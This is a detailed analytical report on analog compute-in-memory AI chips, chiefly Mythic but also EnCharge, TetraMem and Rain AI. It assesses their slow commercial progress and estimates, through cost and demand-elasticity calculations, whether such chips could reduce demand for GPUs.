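Mythic has worked on analog inference chips since 2012, but it has not disclosed revenue or sales volume in its announcements from 2020 to 2026. EnCharge and TetraMem are at earlier stages, and Rain AI, a start-up that designed chips to compute close to memory, has almost shut down. By contrast, digital inference chips from Groq, Cerebras and d-Matrix are in production.

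### Mythic's first two chips

Mythic took eight years to release its first product, the M1108 chip, which it announced in November 2020. It had announced funding rounds of $40 million in March 2018 and $30 million in June 2019.

The M1108's specifications suited drones and cameras well. Electronic Design's *Startup Rolls Out Analog Compute-in-Memory Chip for AI* (2020) reported that the chip could store more than 110 million weights and perform up to 35 trillion operations per second on about 4 watts. Nvidia's Xavier AGX, a digital module, performed up to 32 trillion on 10 to 30 watts. Mythic had started giving the chip to potential customers, and analysts said the company planned to begin mass production in the second half of 2021.

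In May 2021, Mythic raised $70 million for mass production in a round led by BlackRock and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, bringing its total funding to $165.2 million. AIwire's *With $70M in New Series C Funding, Mythic AI Plans Mass Production* (2021) noted that the company had not yet reported any sales revenue. Tim Vehling, who ran product and business development, said customers in video surveillance, industry, virtual reality and drones were interested, but did not name any.

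A month later, Mythic announced a smaller chip, the M1076. In AIwire's *Mythic AI Targets the Edge AI Market* (2021), Vehling explained that the M1108's size was no problem in a server but that embedded products needed smaller components. The new chip was 18% smaller and held 80 million weights. Mythic was not shipping either chip then, but it planned to ship the M1076 by the end of 2021 or early in 2022.

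### Running out of money

In November 2022, Mythic's vice president of engineering, Ty Garibay, wrote on LinkedIn that the company "ran out of runway with the investors before we could get to revenue" (Manners, 2022, *Mythic strapped for cash*).

Mythic had last raised money 18 months earlier, when it took in $70 million. If it spent all of that and no other money, it spent about $3.9 million a month on average. The figure would be higher if it also spent money left from earlier rounds.

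In March, Mythic (2023) announced that three existing investors and two new ones had put in $13 million to rescue it. At its old rate of spending, the money would have lasted little more than three months. The company had restructured around a small team that kept only its most distinctive technology in-house, and Dave Fick, a co-founder, became chief executive.

The same announcement describes the M1076 as "already shipping to high-profile customers like Lockheed Martin." That is hard to reconcile with Garibay's remark four months earlier, unless the shipments had only just begun, were free samples, or were orders too small to matter. Lockheed Martin was also one of Mythic's investors, so its interest is weaker evidence of demand than an unconnected company's order would be.

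Mythic said in 2023 that it would use the money to release a new series, the M2000, and expected to hire more people in 2024 as the series neared production. Three years later, its next chip, called Vanguard, is still in development.

### A second start

In June 2024, Taner Ozcelik, who had founded Nvidia's automotive division, replaced Fick as Mythic's chief executive, and Fick became chief technology officer again. In the announcement, Mythic promised a "brand new software toolkit" and a simpler architecture for the next chip.

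Mythic announced $125 million in new funding in December 2025. The venture capital firm DCVC, a backer since 2016, led the round, and Honda and Lockheed Martin took part. SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025) put the company's total funding at more than $175 million. But Mythic had already reported a total of $178 million in 2023, so the new total should be about $303 million.

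Three deals followed in the first half of 2026. In February, Mythic (2026) announced that Honda's research subsidiary would license its technology and that the two companies would jointly develop a chip for cars. They expect to test prototypes in vehicles by the late 2020s or early 2030s and to start production shortly after successful trials. The announcement gives no licence fee or order size.

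Honda and Mythic imagine cars with more than 100,000 TOPS, which would take 4,000 of the chips Mythic sells today. That much computing would draw more than 800 watts even at the 120 TOPS/W Mythic claims for its architecture, and at least 12 kilowatts at the efficiency of its current chip.

In March, Mythic licensed flash cells from Microchip's subsidiary SST for its next chips. In May, Mythic (2026) announced that it had bought Videantis, a German company that designs digital processors, mainly for cars. Mythic did not publish the price. It wants Videantis to speed up work on the digital half of its future chips.

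Mythic lists Vanguard as available in 2027. GlobalFoundries will make the analog die, and TSMC will make the digital die on a process qualified for cars. Each analog die has 30 million cells, so it would take at least three to hold as many weights as a single M1076 did in 2021.

### Announced, sampled, shipped and deployed

A chip company can announce a product years before anyone uses it. The company usually gives samples to a few customers for testing, then ships chips that customers have ordered, and those customers later start using products that contain the chip. Press releases often make it unclear which of these steps a product has reached. The table shows the step each product had reached by late 2026.

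| Product | Announced | Sampled | Shipped | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1108 | November 2020 | By December 2020 | No shipments reported | No product named |
| Mythic M1076, now called M1 | June 2021 | Planned for July 2021 | By March 2023, according to Mythic; no volume given | No product named |
| Mythic Vanguard | For 2027 | – | – | – |
| EnCharge EN100 | May 2025 | Two early-access rounds | No shipments published | No customer named |
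| TetraMem MLX300 | Tape-out in October 2026 | – | – | – |
| Videantis processor designs (digital) | – | – | More than 25 million chips | Rear-view cameras in cars |

The M1 is the only Mythic chip that customers can get. Mythic describes it as "in customers' hands today" and invites visitors to evaluate it, but does not name any customers on the product page or say how many chips they have.

Mythic's strongest claim of real use is in defence. Its *Defense & Sensing* page says the partnership with Lockheed Martin moves the technology "from prototype to fielded capability", but names no weapon, vehicle or sensor that contains a Mythic chip. The page also says that one of Mythic's defence advisers, who worked at Lockheed Martin for 27 years, will help guide the company from prototypes to established military programmes, which suggests that Mythic is not yet part of any.

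Some of the large numbers in Mythic's publicity refer to other companies' products. In its December 2025 announcement, Mythic said that the "neurons" of its chips are memory cells with 150 billion units shipped. Microchip says these are units of SST's flash technology, which companies widely use to store ordinary code and data.

Mythic says on its home page that its driver-assistance platform "is proven on the road, and operates at scale." As evidence, it cites Videantis's technology, which it says is running in 30 million vehicles. In *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026), Videantis's managing director, Carsten Reuter, explains that most of this success comes from one rear-view camera product. A large semiconductor company made the chip using a design licensed from Videantis, which also sold the software. The chip is digital and uses none of Mythic's analog technology.

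DCVC, which has a large stake in Mythic, makes a stronger claim than Mythic does. Its *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI’s power wall* describes the 120 TOPS/W as a measured figure "validated in production silicon" but names no test. Microchip attributes the figure to the next generation of chips, which will use SST's cells, and Mythic rates the M1 at only 6 to 8 TOPS/W.

Independent evidence is scarce. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists both of Mythic's chips among more than a hundred AI accelerators, but it takes peak speeds and power figures from public materials rather than testing the chips. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024), citing an earlier publication, gives an efficiency of 3.3 TOPS/W for a whole system with Mythic's 80-million-weight chip, and a power draw of 3.73 watts while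 it tracked people's poses. These figures show that the chip could run a useful vision model on a few watts, at roughly half its advertised efficiency.

### EnCharge and TetraMem

EnCharge grew out of Naveen Verma's laboratory at Princeton. The US defence department and its research agency DARPA paid for about five years of the university work, and TSMC gave the researchers access to chip manufacturing. The company launched publicly in December 2022 and announced its EN100 chip in May 2025. At the time, SiliconANGLE's *EnCharge’s EN100 accelerator chip sets the stage* (2025) described the technology as almost ready after more than eight years of development.

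Eighteen months later, EnCharge had not announced a date for general sale. In November 2026, Peddie found no price, shipments, named customers or benchmarks, and treats the chip as not yet in volume production. EnCharge had filled its first group of early-access customers and announced a second.

EnCharge says it has raised more than $144 million. Peddie found a third-party summary that put the total above $450 million, but found no announcement or filing to support that figure and no funding round after February 2025.

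EnCharge AI introduced the EN100 in 2025 as a chip for laptops, workstations and edge devices. By late 2026, according to Peddie, the company was pursuing factories, shops, logistics and defence, with robots to follow. All of these markets are outside data centres, where most of the GPUs that analog chips might replace run.

TetraMem has made more than one chip, but its latest is at an earlier stage. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that the 22-nanometre MLX200 passed tests on finished silicon before the 12-nanometre MLX300 reached tape-out in October. The MLX300 is meant for sound, vision and small language models. Its efficiency of 50 to 80 TOPS/W is still a target, because tape-out comes before the factory makes any chips. Anatrix's AX100, the Chinese chip that solves matrix equations, also reached tape-out in October.

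### Rain AI's missing customer

Unlike many chip start-ups, Rain AI had a famous prospective customer, OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, invested in Rain in 2018. In 2019, according to The Information, OpenAI signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they became available.

The letter was not binding and depended on a successful pilot of the chips. OpenAI never bought any. Eight years after its founding, Rain tried to sell the whole company but found no buyer. Almost all its employees left, and OpenAI bought some of its patents.

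Rain may not be an example of an analog failure, because The Information describes its patents as covering computation closer to the chip's memory, and such a design could be digital or analog. The case is more useful as a warning about letters of intent. Honda's agreement with Mythic is a firmer commitment because it includes a licence and joint development, but production still depends on successful trials.

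### Chips for sensors

Some analog companies have avoided competing with GPUs. Aspinity's AML100 continuously analyses a sensor's signal and wakes a more powerful processor when it detects something relevant. Moyer reports in *Aspinity Tackles Analog Variability* that the company, founded in 2015, had raised $19 million in total, about a sixteenth of Mythic's funding. Reuther and colleagues also list the AML100's successor, the AML200.

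Syntiant makes chips for a similar market, including ones that recognise a spoken wake word, but it is unclear whether they are analog. Reuther and colleagues call them analog in their text but list them as "manycore" in their table, which lists Mythic's and Aspinity's chips as analog. Their survey uses "manycore" to mean a grid of many small processors, which is a digital design. Syntiant's sales would therefore be poor evidence of demand for analog computing.

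These sensor chips could succeed without reducing the demand for GPUs. A chip that listens for a wake word replaces a small digital processor or lets one sleep longer. It might even increase requests to data centres, by making it practical to leave voice control on in more devices.

### Why sales have been so slow

Garibay's remark explains when Mythic ran out of money, but not why customers had not ordered enough chips before then. The common explanations are slow development, difficult software, the cost of calibration and testing, small markets, and models that became too large for the chips. The cases support some of these explanations much better than others.

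Analog chips have been slow to develop. Mythic needed eight years to announce a chip, EnCharge needed more than eight, and Rain never delivered one that OpenAI would buy. Digital chips kept improving in the meantime. In 2020, Mythic could point to an Nvidia module that drew several times as much power as its own chip for about the same speed. In 2026, Mythic still offers its 2021 chip, and Nvidia's Rubin GPU does about as many 8-bit operations per watt.

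Slow development explains Mythic's position today better than it explains the company's collapse in 2022. The M1076 was little more than a year old then and still looked efficient next to competing digital chips. The delay between samples and orders probably hurt Mythic more at that time. Potential customers had the M1108 by December 2020, but Mythic still had no revenue two years later.

Software may account for much of that delay. *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* describes how Mythic's tools adapt a trained network to suit the analog arrays and then compile it for the chip. The customer has to check that the adapted model is still accurate enough, and repeat the check whenever the original model changes. Most models run on a GPU without this work.

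Mythic's behaviour supports the software explanation, because a company whose tools customers liked would have had little reason to rebuild them. Mythic had tools for PyTorch and TensorFlow when it launched the M1108 in 2020. In 2021 it said it would spend part of its new funding on software. In 2024 it promised a new toolkit that would make analog computing "easier to use than ever", and in 2025 it said it had rebuilt the software completely.

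But digital start-ups also have to persuade customers to leave Nvidia's software, and some have succeeded, so difficult software cannot be the whole explanation.

Analog chips probably require more calibration than digital ones. According to DCVC, each of Mythic's current chips has nearly 20,000 analog-to-digital converters. The factory or the customer has to correct for differences between these converters, and also program and check up to 80 million weights. Moyer writes that variations in manufacturing and operating conditions have plagued other analog AI efforts too.

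How much this adds to the price of a chip is unknown, because the companies do not publish their testing costs or the share of chips that fail. Vanguard's design would at least reduce the number of converters, with 4,096 for 30 million cells, or one for about every 7,300. The M1 has one for about every 4,000 weights. Mythic presents this as a gain in density and does not mention testing.

The markets for edge devices seem large enough to support a chip company. Videantis's designs are in more than 25 million chips, and Reuter says that a single camera product is in over 30 million cars. The two counts don't quite match, but either would be a large success for an analog chip.

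These markets are slow to enter and leave little money for the chip's designer. Videantis and the car-parts maker Continental spent two years on the camera, including the work needed to meet safety standards. Reuter says that no competitor could do the job at the same price. Yet Videantis had only about 20 employees, and making even a few research chips was a huge effort. Licence fees from a camera chip can support a company of that size, but one that spends $4 million a month needs much more income.

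If Mythic earned a profit of $10 on each chip, it would have to sell 400,000 chips a month to cover $4 million in monthly costs. Even at a profit of $50, it would have to sell 80,000. These profits are guesses, since Mythic doesn't publish prices, but at either one, a few defence projects or a small run of industrial cameras would not have saved the company.

The growth of AI models cannot explain the collapse in 2022. Mythic was selling to makers of cameras and drones, which used small vision models. ResNet-50, the network Mythic used to advertise the M1108's speed, has about 25 million weights, so the chip could hold four copies of it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three weeks after Garibay's post, and most of the demand for chips that run large language models came later.

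Analog companies now want to sell chips that run language models, but limited capacity is a major obstacle. The MLX300 can hold 64 million weights, so even Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest language models in common use, would need about 20 of them. Vanguard's small analog dies and the EN100's slow memory are similar obstacles.

Funding is a sixth explanation and may be as important as any of the others. In the month before Mythic raised its $70 million in 2021, AIwire reported rounds of $300 million for Groq and $676 million for SambaNova, both digital chip companies. That money gave them far more time to find customers. Mythic arguably needed more money than they did because its technology was new and difficult, but it had much less.

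Many digital chip start-ups have also failed. Reuther and colleagues report that AMD took over the staff of Untether AI, that Esperanto was closing down, and that AlphaICs seemed to be out of business. They regard this as normal for the industry. Analog chips may have a lower chance of success than digital ones, but there have been too few analog companies to measure the difference.

### What the companies say has changed

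Ozcelik's main argument is that Mythic now has proper digital hardware to pair with its analog arrays. In the interview with Harold, he says that the work the arrays can't do has to be efficient too. Mythic had already combined the two to some extent in the M1108, where every tile contained a small digital processor and a vector engine. Vanguard would put the digital work on a separate die, but using two dies from two manufacturers also makes the product more complicated.

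The purchase of Videantis gave Mythic engineers who know how to get a processor through safety qualification and into mass-produced cars, which Mythic had never done. This is probably the most valuable change for the Honda project. It helps much less with data centres, where Videantis has no comparable record.

Mythic also says that its software is ready. The current toolkit accepts models from PyTorch, TensorFlow and ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, and Mythic reports that an unnamed German research study gave it the highest maturity rating among in-memory processors. A lead over other in-memory chips would be a modest achievement, because customers will compare the toolkit with Nvidia's. The *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing* judged in 2024 that in-memory prototypes based on newer memories were still far behind digital platforms, which support many kinds of models from start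 to finish.

Licensing the flash cell removes some manufacturing risk. SST has already developed an analog version of the cell on 40- and 28-nanometre processes, and the ten largest chip foundries all license its ordinary flash. But most of the 150 billion units shipped were used to store digital data, which is easier than analog computing.

Verma of EnCharge argues that noise held back earlier analog chips, and that precise capacitors, which ordinary foundries can make, have solved the problem. He also says that the chip looks the same as a GPU to software. The physics behind the first claim is sound, but customers can judge both claims only by running their own models, which Peddie advises software companies to do before they rely on the chip.

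Both companies also say that energy has become the main limit on AI, so buyers will now accept an unfamiliar chip to save power. This is plausible for drones and robots, where a lower-power chip allows a smaller battery. But Mythic made much the same argument for drones and cameras in 2020, when it was already promising up to ten times less power than competing products. It ran out of money before customers placed significant orders.

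At its old rate of spending, Mythic's $125 million would last until about August 2028. The money could run out sooner, because Mythic now also has to pay Videantis's staff and develop a 5-nanometre die, or later if Honda pays substantial fees. Cars with the Honda chip may not go into production until the 2030s, so Mythic will probably have to ask investors for more money before then unless Vanguard sells well soon after its release in 2027.

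## Whether analog chips would reduce demand for GPUs

An analog chip reduces demand for GPUs only if its buyer uses it for work that a GPU would otherwise have done. The amount of work that could shift this way depends on three shares: the share of AI computing that goes to inference, the share of inference that suits analog arrays, and the share of that suitable work that moves by a given date. Several firms publish estimates of the first share, but the other two matter more and are closer to guesses.

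### How much work could move

OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) puts inference at about two thirds of computing across the industry, up from one third in 2023. Futurum Group measures spending instead, and expects inference to rise from 58.6% of the total for AI platform infrastructure to 71.7% in 2030. ABI Research's *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) gives the lowest estimate, with inference overtaking training only by 2033. A range of 50 to 72% seems fair for inference's share in 2030. ABI's forecast would put the low end slightly under 50%, which would hardly change the result.

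Nobody seems to have measured how much inference suits analog arrays. If the chips stay too small for large models, they might suit 10% of the inference that data centres run, mostly small, stable models that handle short texts. If they become dense enough for large models, and those models tolerate analog errors, arrays could do most of the multiplication by weights in decode. GPUs would still do prefill and attention, so 40% of inference would be a generous estimate of the arrays' share.

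Much AI computing is also unrelated to chatbots. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Part of the rest goes to recommendation systems, which choose which posts and advertisements people see. Companies update those models often, so memory that is slow to write is poorly suited to them.

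The record of Nvidia's other challengers is the best guide to how much of the suitable work would move to analog chips. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing, and Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Google and Amazon could install their chips in their own data centres, an advantage that a start-up lacks. AMD's GPUs are far easier to substitute for Nvidia's than analog chips are, yet Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, finds that AMD is growing with the market without taking share from Nvidia. Mythic's next chip is due in 2027 and is far too small for a large language model, so a useful data-centre version would probably arrive near the end of the decade at the earliest. For the share of suitable work that moves to analog chips by 2030, 1% seems a reasonable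 low estimate and 10% a very optimistic one.

| | Low, 2030 | High, 2030 | High, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing that goes to inference | 50% | 72% | 75% |
| Inference that suits analog arrays | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Suitable work that moves to them | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| AI computing displaced | 0.05% | 2.9% | 11% |

The 2035 column is little more than speculation, but one very large buyer could make the high estimate for 2030 come true. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing. If a customer of that size spent half its computing on inference and moved 40% of that to analog chips, it would displace 2 to 3% of the world total. OpenAI's Jalapeño shows that such a buyer will adopt a new chip, although that one is digital and OpenAI helped design it.

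Growth in AI computing would soon make up for a loss of this size. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, losing 2.9% of the work to analog chips would delay the growth of GPU demand by nine days, and losing 11% would delay it by about five weeks. If growth slowed to 70% a year, the delays would be about three weeks and twelve weeks.

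Analog chips in cameras and cars hardly affect these figures, because they mostly replace other small chips. Deloitte doubts that cheap inference chips in everyday devices will reduce the need for large data centres, though some people expect them to.

### AI-written code and the move away from Nvidia

Software is one reason to expect slow adoption of analog chips. Programmers have spent years writing and tuning kernels for Nvidia's chips. Kernels are the low-level routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication, and a company that switches to another chip needs new kernels.

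AI can now write many of the kernels. Anthropic said in November 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had got prompt processing for one model running on AMD's MI355X GPU in about three days, a job that had previously taken up to 12 months. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* that the AI wrote almost all the kernels on its own. Prompt processing is only part of serving a model, but cutting the time from months to days would remove much of the work of trying a new chip.

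The same ability makes companies' existing chips cheaper to use. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that the company's Sol model rewrote production kernels in a human-led process, and that this work helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%.

Easier software will probably help analog chips less than it helps AMD's. Kernels for different GPUs have a lot in common, and the GPUs give nearly the same answers. Moving to an analog chip also takes accuracy checks, calibration and perhaps retraining. AI agents could do that work too, but they can't make the cells more precise. AMD, Google and the makers of digital inference chips also have products that customers can switch to now. Easier software may therefore take work away from Nvidia without bringing much of it to analog chips.

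### What it costs to run a GPU

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI modelled a data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, all of it Nvidia GB200 systems, and put the total cost at $8.5 million per megawatt per year, or $8.5 billion for the whole site. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the brokerage Bernstein estimates that a site of this size uses about $1.3 billion of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity is therefore about 15% of the total, or 8% if the electricity price is halved. Nearly all of the rest pays for hardware and buildings, since such a site needs very few staff.

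A chip that used no electricity but otherwise cost as much as a GPU would cut the cost of a token by at most 15%. The real saving would be smaller, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity. Epoch AI allows for these by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5, which implies that the chips themselves account for about 40% of the electricity, or 6% of the total cost. Cooler chips would also need less cooling equipment, but Bernstein puts cooling at only about 4% of the cost of a data centre.

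ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* similarly finds that better chips give American data centres more computing for their money than Chinese ones, despite China's cheaper electricity.

Because hardware is so expensive, keeping chips busy usually saves more money than making them more efficient. *From Chips to Grids*, by interface, reports typical utilisation of 30 to 40% in clusters that serve many clients. An operator who raised it from 35 to 70% would halve the hardware cost of each token. Analog chips with permanent weights are harder to keep busy, because they can't switch to another model when demand for theirs is low.

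The electricity bill understates the value of efficiency when a data centre can't get more power. If a site is limited to a 1-gigawatt connection, a chip that produces twice as many tokens per kilowatt-hour lets the operator sell twice as many tokens from that site. The operator might pay as much per token for such a chip as for a GPU, or more, but the benefit would then be extra output rather than lower spending.

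### Mythic's claim of 80 times lower cost

Mythic claims that its next-generation chips will cost up to 80 times less per million tokens than the latest GPUs. It puts the cost at half a cent for a model with 100 billion weights and 4 cents for one with a trillion. All of these figures come from internal benchmarks. Electricity is such a small part of the cost that a chip would also need far cheaper hardware to make tokens 80 times cheaper.

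The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes the cost of running models of about the same sizes on GPUs, based on benchmark runs and what it costs a large cloud company to own the chips. The smaller model is OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 120 billion weights (*gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar*), and the larger is Moonshot's Kimi K2, with a trillion (*Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*). The table shows the cost per million tokens on Nvidia's GB200. The more expensive settings deliver tokens to each user faster.

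| Size of model | Mythic's claim | GB200, cheapest setting listed | GB200, most expensive setting listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 120 billion weights | 0.5 cents | 1.5 cents | 5.8 cents |
| 1 trillion weights | 4 cents | 3.9 cents | 70 cents |

According to SemiAnalysis's figures, a GPU already matches the cost that Mythic promises for the larger model. At the most expensive settings, Mythic's advantage would be about 12-fold for the smaller model and 17-fold for the larger.

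The comparison depends on which tokens each company counts. SemiAnalysis divides the cost by all tokens, and its test uses about 8,000 prompt tokens for every 1,000 answer tokens. Mythic doesn't say which tokens it counts. If its 4 cents covers only answer tokens, the GPU figures have to be multiplied by nine, which makes them 35 cents to $6.30 for the larger model. Mythic's advantage would then be between 9-fold and about 160-fold. An 80-fold advantage over 4 cents implies a GPU cost of $3.20, and SemiAnalysis's figure for 103 tokens per second per user, multiplied by nine, is close to $3. So the claim may well describe a real GPU running at a fast, expensive setting.

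GPU costs are also falling quickly. According to SemiAnalysis data cited by Converge Digest, Nvidia's GB300 produces tokens for up to 35 times less than the company's previous generation in applications that need fast answers. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists 1.1 cents per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 for a long coding session with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. That is well below Mythic's 4 cents for a smaller model, though many of the coding session's tokens are probably repeated input, which costs very little to process.

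Whether Mythic could reach 4 cents per million tokens depends on the price of its hardware, which it hasn't published. Its current chip suggests how low that price would have to be. The chip takes 9.6 microseconds to use all its weights once, so even with every array always busy, one copy of a model that uses every weight for every token can produce at most about 104,000 tokens per second. That is 13 trillion tokens over four years, which would bring in about $525,000 at 4 cents per million. The trillion-weight model needs 12,500 of these chips. At 3 watts each, their electricity would cost about $200,000 over the same period, which leaves $26 per chip for the chip itself, its board, the servers and the building.

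If a mixture-of-experts model used only one thirtieth of its weights for each token, the same arrays could serve up to 30 times as many tokens, though the layers that every token uses would need some extra copies. The budget would then rise to about $1,200 per chip, which sounds achievable. But the system would need more than 60,000 simultaneous users at 50 tokens per second each, and other hardware would have to hold their KV caches and compute attention. Mythic's low cost therefore seems possible only for a sparse model with a very large number of users, unless its next chips are much cheaper per weight.

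### When cheaper tokens raise spending

Lower costs don't necessarily mean lower spending, because people buy more of something when its price falls. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If e stays the same at every price and the price falls by a factor k, then purchases rise by a factor of k^e. Spending is price times quantity, so it changes by a factor of

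k^e ÷ k = k^(e − 1)

A price cut reduces spending if e is below 1 and raises it if e is above 1. The table shows three price cuts, and the smallest is the one users would get if electricity were free.

| Price cut | Tokens used, e = 0.5 | Spending, e = 0.5 | Tokens used, e = 1.5 | Spending, e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.08 times | 0.92 times | 1.3 times | 1.08 times |
| 10-fold | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 32 times | 3.2 times |
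| 80-fold | 8.9 times | 0.11 times | 720 times | 8.9 times |

If Mythic's 80-fold claim held for all AI services, spending could therefore fall by 89% or grow almost ninefold, depending on e.

Jevons' paradox is the case in which efficiency raises total use. Hull and Sattath (2026) trace it to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1866 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Their paper, *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, shows that cryptocurrency mining that also does useful calculations can increase electricity use if demand for the calculations is elastic, meaning that e is above 1.

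Their basic model assumes that all costs are electricity, which is far from true of AI. Suppose an analog chip cut electricity per token by 90% without changing any other cost. If electricity were 15% of total cost, the price would fall by 13.5%. Even with e at 1.5, people would use only about 24% more tokens, and total electricity use would fall by almost 88%. For energy savings to increase electricity use, hardware would also have to become much cheaper, or a power shortage would have to be limiting supply.

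### How buyers have responded to lower prices

Estimates of e for computing range from about 0.5 to a little over 1. Hull and Sattath estimated it at 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, but more recent studies of cloud computing give 0.63 to 0.94 for most customers, and about 0.5 in one case. These estimates are for rented computers in general, and nobody knows how well they apply to AI.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the price elasticity of demand for language models directly. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy the same open model from several providers. When one provider cut its price by 1%, its sales rose by about 1.1%. Some of the added sales came from customers of other providers, so the elasticity for the whole market must be lower. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Jevons' paradox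 is unlikely in the short run. They add that companies may take years to find new uses for cheaper AI, so the long-run response could be larger.

In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by about 80% after making its systems more efficient, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenRouter was already offering a temporary discount, which brought the total reduction to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra, a larger model. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. These increases correspond to an e of 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra. But about three quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from OpenAI's competitors, so total demand grew much less. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, according to Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu's *AI Premium*, so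 its customers may be unusual.

Business spending data suggest a weaker response to lower prices. In *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. In August, the heaviest users cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%, while prices fell by very roughly 30%. If lower prices were the only reason spending changed, e would be about 0.7.

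Companies had also begun to control their AI budgets, and part of the fall in the average price came from customers choosing cheaper models. Kharazian writes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45%, and that some businesses had made cheaper models the default.

Over longer periods, AI prices have fallen while spending has risen. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Even the slowest of those price declines compounds to 81-fold in two years, about as much as Mythic promises, and demand for GPUs kept growing.

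This makes a collapse in GPU demand after a large price cut look unlikely, but it doesn't prove that e is above 1, because the models also improved and could do work that nobody would have paid for before. The evidence suggests that e is between 0.5 and 1 over a period of months, though it could easily be higher over several years.

### GPUs and analog chips working together

In its funding announcement, Mythic presents its chips as a way "to augment GPUs", not as a replacement for them. Its chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, expects the chips to work alongside GPUs, as GPUs came to work alongside ordinary processors. Nvidia's systems with Groq chips already divide a language model's work in a similar way.

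In such a system, each token needs less GPU time, but lower prices increase the number of tokens. Suppose that analog chips take over half of the GPU work for each token and do it for a fifth of the cost. The cost per token then falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so k is about 1.67. GPU demand changes by a factor of

0.5 × 1.67^e

GPU demand falls by 35% if e is 0.5 and rises by 8% if e is 1.5. It stays the same if e is about 1.36, which is higher than the estimates for the whole market. Analog chips that worked well in data centres would therefore probably reduce GPU demand for that kind of inference at first, even if people used more tokens as a result.

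Training could offset some of the lost demand for GPUs. If inference became cheaper and more profitable, AI companies would have more money and more reason to train better models, and they would need GPUs or similar digital chips to do it. An AI company with a fixed computing budget might move what it saved on inference into research and buy as many GPUs as before.

### Which shortages analog chips would ease

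A shortage of GPUs also protects Nvidia's sales, because any GPU that one customer gives up can go to another. In the spring of 2026, demand for AI computing was growing faster than supply. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how the rent for four-year-old H100 GPUs began to rise sharply after falling. Epoch AI estimated that the price of GPU time rose about 30% in the first months of the year. During such a shortage, a few analog chips would shorten the queue for GPUs without reducing the number sold.

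How much analog chips could add to supply depends on what is scarce. The table applies only to flash-based chips, because designs like EnCharge's still load their weights from outside memory.

| Scarce input | How analog chips could help | What limits the help |
|---|---|---|
| HBM and other DRAM | Weights stay in flash | KV caches still need DRAM |
| Advanced packaging | No HBM to connect to the processor | Stacked or paired dies need packaging of their own |
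| Wafers from the newest processes | The analog die can use a 28-nanometre process | The digital die in Mythic's Vanguard uses 5 nanometres |
| Power and grid connections | Less electricity per token | Servers, networks and attention still need power |

Analog chips would probably help most by easing the memory shortage. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's DRAM production in 2026 and 69% in 2027, and the shortage has already raised the prices of laptops and phones. At 8 bits per weight, moving a copy of a trillion-weight model from HBM to flash would free a terabyte of HBM. Long texts would reduce the benefit because they need large KV caches.

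A design based on 3D NAND would instead compete with solid-state drives for wafers. It needs only about three flash wafers per trillion weights, but it also needs an equal number of logic wafers, and factories that can bond the two.

The supply of wafers made with older processes doesn't look like a serious obstacle for chips such as Mythic's, if the chips stay busy. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the texts. To take on 2.9% of that work, analog chips would have to produce 15 to 580 million tokens per second. Each copy of the model would produce 104,000 tokens per second and need about 17 wafers of 28-nanometre flash, so the total would be between 2,400 and 95,000 wafers. Large chip factories process tens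 of thousands of wafers a month. But the chips would need ten times as many wafers if the arrays were busy only a tenth of the time, and total demand for AI will be much larger by 2030.

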